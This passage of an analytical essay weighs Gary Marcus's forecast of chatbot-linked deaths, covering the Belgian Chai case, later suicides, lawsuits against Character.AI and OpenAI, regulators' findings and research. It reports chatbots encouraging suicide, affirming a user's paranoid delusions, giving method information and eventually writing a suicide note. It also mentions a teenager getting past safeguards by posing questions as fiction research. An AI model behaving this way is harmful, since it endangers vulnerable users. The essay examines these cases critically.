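Marcus sees the case as one of incompetence, writing that chatbots are neither reliable nor truthful and do not understand human psychology. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the model was instead capable but had the wrong goal. Another replied that OpenAI's standard methods were enough to keep ChatGPT from encouraging suicide, and that EleutherAI and Chai had released models without using them. Later cases involving ChatGPT make this view of OpenAI's methods look too optimistic. A third commenter considered such an outcome entirely predictable from a company that optimises its chatbots for engagement.

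Chai's training rewarded replies that kept people talking, which supports the last view. Dewitte makes a similar argument in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* about the outside developers who create many of the app's characters. He writes that Chai left part of the safety work to them while rewarding them for engagement. For this reason, he and his colleagues chose Chai for their complaints to Belgium's data protection authority and economy ministry. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, although its founders had announced such a feature in 2023.

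But engagement cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-3 told a pretend patient to commit suicide in Nabla's test, though nobody had trained it to keep users on an app. Engagement training also explains Eliza's declarations of love better than its last questions, since a user who dies stops sending messages. An unreliable model can produce a dangerous reply without such training, but Chai also gave a lonely man a reason to keep coming back.

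The LessWrong commenters also disagreed about whom to blame. One wrote that EleutherAI had "spilled blood" by releasing GPT-J. According to *Companionship without privacy*, EleutherAI, a non-profit collective of researchers, published the pre-trained model, while Chai fine-tuned its own version and ran the app. Chai chose the audience and the goal of the training, as one of its founders acknowledged, so most of the responsibility is Chai's. At the Senate hearing, Marcus referred to an "open-source large language model", the part of the product for which Chai was least responsible.

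### The open letter and the consumer complaint

In his post, Marcus asked readers to sign an open letter by Belgian academics. According to the reader who brought up *Werther*, the letter identifies "manipulative AI" as the danger, because people can't help responding to chatbots. De Ketelaere similarly told Lovens that companies complain of users manipulating chatbots when, to her knowledge, the chatbots manipulate users. She wanted the European Union to class chatbots as a "high" or "unacceptable" risk, and compared them to medicines, which companies must test for side effects before selling them. Chai ran large tests on its users, but these measured how long they stayed.

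*Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp*, addressed to the economy ministry and dated 3 June 2023, states without qualification that interaction with the chatbot "contributed to a suicide", citing only press reports. Its legal argument does not depend on this claim, so the authorities could accept the argument and act against the company without deciding why Pierre died. Belgian law requires producers to make sure that their products are reasonably safe in foreseeable use. Dewitte and his colleagues argue that Chai broke this rule by selling chatbots that could encourage suicidal thoughts, without adequate warnings or any real barrier to minors.

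### How the claim grew in the retelling

Many people encountered a stronger version of the case than the one Marcus defended. De Standaard's article says that the chatbot "seemed to encourage" Pierre's sacrifice. Its headline drops "seemed", and the title of the LessWrong translation changes "encourages" to "convinces". Another LessWrong user posted Verheyden's sceptical article with a one-line summary saying that the chatbot had recommended suicide, which Verheyden doubts. According to The Deep Dive, Beauchamp argued that AI was not to blame because Eliza had a crisis-intervention feature, but Chai added that feature after the death.

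The Brussels Times corrected its text but kept a headline that named ChatGPT. The two versions of its article quote the minister, Mathieu Michel, differently. In one he warns of the dangers of ChatGPT, while in the other he says that ChatGPT has shown the public what AI can do and warns about AI in general.

Public databases of AI incidents give different accounts of the cause. The AI Incident Database titles the case "Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot", which states only that the death came after the conversation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to write its labels. The label in its entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* states that the death "directly resulted" from the interaction, and in the next sentence that use of the system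 "indirectly led" to harm. It also describes the chatbot as ChatGPT-based, although the summary above it correctly names GPT-J. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views, but a researcher who relied on these labels to count incidents would record a cause that no investigation has established.

By 2025 the strong version was being used as a premise for other arguments. The novelist Stephen Marche used it in a *New York Times* review of *The AI Con*, a book sceptical of the claims made for AI, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. He wrote that no "merely mechanical object" had ever talked somebody into suicide before, and took this as evidence of "an extraordinary new power". In *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, Muldowney and Bender (2025) asked in reply whether that was a good thing. Hanna remarked that by this standard student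 loans were an incredible innovation.

Both replies are about whether such a power would deserve admiration. Neither challenges Marche's premise that Eliza talked Pierre into suicide, which the evidence cannot establish. Muldowney and Bender even strengthen it by writing that the chatbot gave Pierre dangerous information "with very little prompting", but Vice used those words to describe what happened when its own reporters tried the app.

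## Later deaths, lawsuits and studies, 2023 to 2026

### A death that took nearly two years to come to light

A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide in November 2023, eight months after La Libre published its interview with Claire. The girl had talked at length with several chatbots on Character.AI and had told one of them about her suicidal thoughts. The public learned of this only in September 2025, when her family sued the company.

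Her death shows how much the verdict on Marcus's forecast depended on somebody coming forward. If Claire had kept silent, the forecast would have looked wrong at the end of 2023. A judge who required only that the death happen that year would then have had to reverse the verdict in 2025, but a judge who also required that it be reported that year would not.

The delay also means that nobody can be certain the Belgian death was the first, because relatives may still find older conversations. Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025 at 29. According to MPR News, her parents learned months later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop, that she had been confiding in ChatGPT.

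### The murder scenario

Marcus's essay began with a murder by someone a chatbot had encouraged to kill. The closest later case is that of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker. Police say he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. ChatGPT affirmed his fear that she had put drugs in his car's air vents. It also told him that a restaurant receipt contained symbols linking her to a demon.

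The chats that Soelberg made public contain no discussion of killing his mother, and the estate says that OpenAI has withheld the full history. On the public evidence, ChatGPT strengthened his false belief that he had reason to fear her but did not urge him to act on it. The case is closer to Marcus's argument about unreliable models that fool people than to his opening scene.

A closer match to that scene occurred before Marcus wrote it. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a Replika chatbot had encouraged his plan. Psychiatric Times (2025), in a collection of reported chatbot harms, describes what appears to be this case as a stress test of the app. Chail's plan was real, and a British court sentenced him to nine years in October 2023. Nobody was hurt. The chatbot's role emerged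 only in the court proceedings, so Marcus could not have cited the case in 2022.

### The lawsuits

The product-liability suits that Marcus expected have also come. The first major test was Garcia v. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia brought in October 2024 against the company behind Character.AI. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida that February at 14. She alleges that he became intensely attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* and withdrew from other people. She says that in his last conversation with the chatbot, it asked him to come home to it after he had expressed suicidal thoughts.

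The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge allowed most of the case to continue and wrote that she was "not prepared" to accept this argument at that stage. She also let the claims treat the chatbot as a product, which eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026) considers important for the later suits against OpenAI. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so her ruling did not determine why the boy died. In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, the company and its co-defendants, including Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

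Raine v. OpenAI is still open. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They bring claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted. They point out that the company uses such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

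OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character, which it calls "misuse".

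Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves. But his history matters a great deal to whether the same harm would have happened without that conduct, in which case the conduct does not count as a substantial factor. The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI had built in a safeguard, and also that ChatGPT could detect the danger and continued the conversation. The argument about misuse concerns who should bear the blame and has little to do with how the replies affected him.

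The Raines have better access to evidence than anyone trying to understand Pierre's death. Their case includes the chat logs, and a court can order each side to hand over documents that a newspaper could never obtain.

The lawsuits have moved slowly. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits against OpenAI for coordinated handling, including those of the Raines and the Adams estate. OpenAI supported the move, but both of those plaintiffs opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken over, and in August he appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

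*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company from strict product liability. Under strict liability, plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness. In either case, they would have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

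A separate suit over the two Connecticut deaths is before a federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). This ruling was also procedural. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have heard the evidence and decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

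Marcus correctly predicted the form of the litigation, but governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

### What happened to the complaints against Chai

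The Belgian case has led to much less. The complaints that Dewitte and his colleagues prepared became public in August 2023, when their group, the Safe AI Companion Collective, filed them with the data protection authority and the economy ministry. The group objected to weak age checks, unclear handling of personal data and the danger for suicidal users. De Ketelaere, who had put Claire's family in touch with La Libre, belonged to the group, so the complaints do not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting.

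Belgian authorities began an investigation in July 2024, almost a year later. Neither authority has announced an outcome.

Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of the Italian privacy regulator, tried Chai himself and described the result in September 2024. When he told the companion he had made that he was tired of living, it encouraged him. His test has the same limits as the reporters' tests in 2023, but it came about eighteen months after Chai's founders announced their new warning.

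In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Chai and three other companion-app providers legal notices requiring them to answer her questions. Because she could compel answers, her findings of March 2026 are better evidence of how Chai operated than outside testing could provide. Chai had failed to direct users to help after detecting self-harm in their messages, and it had not acted against users younger than its own terms allowed. The first failure is more serious, because detecting such messages is the difficult part and Chai had already done it. By the time the findings appeared, Chai had stopped offering free access in Australia. The findings suggest that the gap De Standaard found in spring 2023 was more than an oversight by a young company, though they cannot explain a death that year.

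### Evidence beyond single cases

Single cases cannot show how often chatbots do harm, or whether they prevent more deaths than they contribute to. The largest figure available is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent. MPR News calculates that, with 900 million users, this comes to about 1.35 million people a week.

This figure measures, by the company's own methods, how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT. It does not show whether the conversations make things worse, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already suicidal. Answering that question would require knowing how similar people fare without such conversations.

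Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They reported in 2026 that 38 patients had used them with potentially harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. These figures don't give a reliable rate, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search must have missed cases. Even where a doctor noted that a patient got worse while using a chatbot, the illness may have driven the use. The records do show that the problem extends beyond people whose families go to newspapers or lawyers.

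There is also evidence of benefit, some of it older than Marcus's essay. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, at a time when the app ran partly on GPT-3. Thirty of them (3 percent) reported that Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts, according to results published in 2024. These are users' own accounts, without a comparison group. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and people who had a bad experience were less likely to still be using the app. News reports have the opposite bias, because a conversation that keeps someone alive rarely becomes news. Claire's belief that her husband would have lived without Eliza is the same kind of evidence as these students' belief that they might have died without Replika, and it is hard to see why only one should count.

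A randomised trial could separate cause from coincidence, but suicide is so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year without a chatbot, and that using one raises the rate by a tenth, to 11 in 100,000. For the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group would need roughly:

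7.84 × (0.00010 + 0.00011) / (0.00001)² ≈ 16.5 million people

They would have to be followed for a year. Chai needed groups of only about 10,000 users to find out which replies brought them back. Companies could more realistically test whether changing the chatbot affects how often users later express suicidal intent, which is much more common than death but only a proxy for it.

How chatbots respond is easier to measure. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times, so their results, unlike those of the Nabla test, show how often a given kind of reply occurs. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, but ChatGPT directly answered more than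 three-quarters of those in the category below. In OpenAI's own test that October, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and MPR News reports that most companies tightened their safeguards over the following year. But the Lebanese family in the San Francisco litigation alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with their 15-year-old son in spring 2026.

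Rottenberg's log of nearly 1,800 pages shows what a test of single replies can miss. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to see a professional and gave her the number of a crisis line, which most tests would mark as a good answer. It refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it the third time she asked. Her mother's main complaint is that Rottenberg could confide her despair to the chatbot, and so shared less of it with her friends, her parents or her therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. If her mother is right, even a chatbot that never encourages suicide could contribute to one. But the log cannot show whether Rottenberg would otherwise have told anyone else.

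In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that partly addresses this problem. Users can name a trusted contact, and the company alerts that person if its staff judge a safety concern to be serious. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told MPR News that it was "a small step in the right direction", since it is optional and a user can open another account.

### Did hundreds or thousands of cases follow?

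In his April 2023 post, Marcus also expected further incidents, perhaps hundreds or thousands. This forecast is even harder to judge than the first because he set no deadline and did not define "incident".

If he meant deaths publicly tied to a chatbot, the total by late 2026 is in the dozens, even counting killings by people who apparently used ChatGPT only to look things up. If he meant dangerous replies to people in distress, thousands is probably far too low. If ChatGPT replied badly to just one in a thousand of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal intent in a week, that would be 1,350 incidents a week from one product.

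The number of deaths to which a chatbot contributed, reported or not, lies somewhere in between, and nobody has a sound way to count them. Lawsuits are a poor substitute, because a jump in their number can reflect the work of lawyers as much as a change in the danger. Two legal organisations filed seven of the suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025, and only four of those concerned suicides (Fortune, 2025).

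In January 2026 Marcus restated his original forecast, counted at least eight wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and wrote that "it's just getting worse". The number of known cases was rising. But ChatGPT had about nine times as many users as in early 2023, so cases would have multiplied even if the risk to each user had stayed the same or fallen somewhat.

His new phrase, "chatbot-related death", makes a first case harder to verify than the essay's "publicly tied" does, because an earlier death could have been related to a chatbot without anyone reporting it.

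Of the new cases, Austin Gordon's alarmed Marcus most. Gordon, a 40-year-old American, died in the autumn of 2025. According to a report Marcus quotes, the logs show that Gordon tried to resist ChatGPT's alleged encouragement to take his own life. Eliza, by contrast, mostly agreed with Pierre. If Gordon argued against dying and ChatGPT changed his mind, his logs would be stronger evidence of influence than anything La Libre printed. His mother has sued OpenAI, so a court may examine the full exchange.
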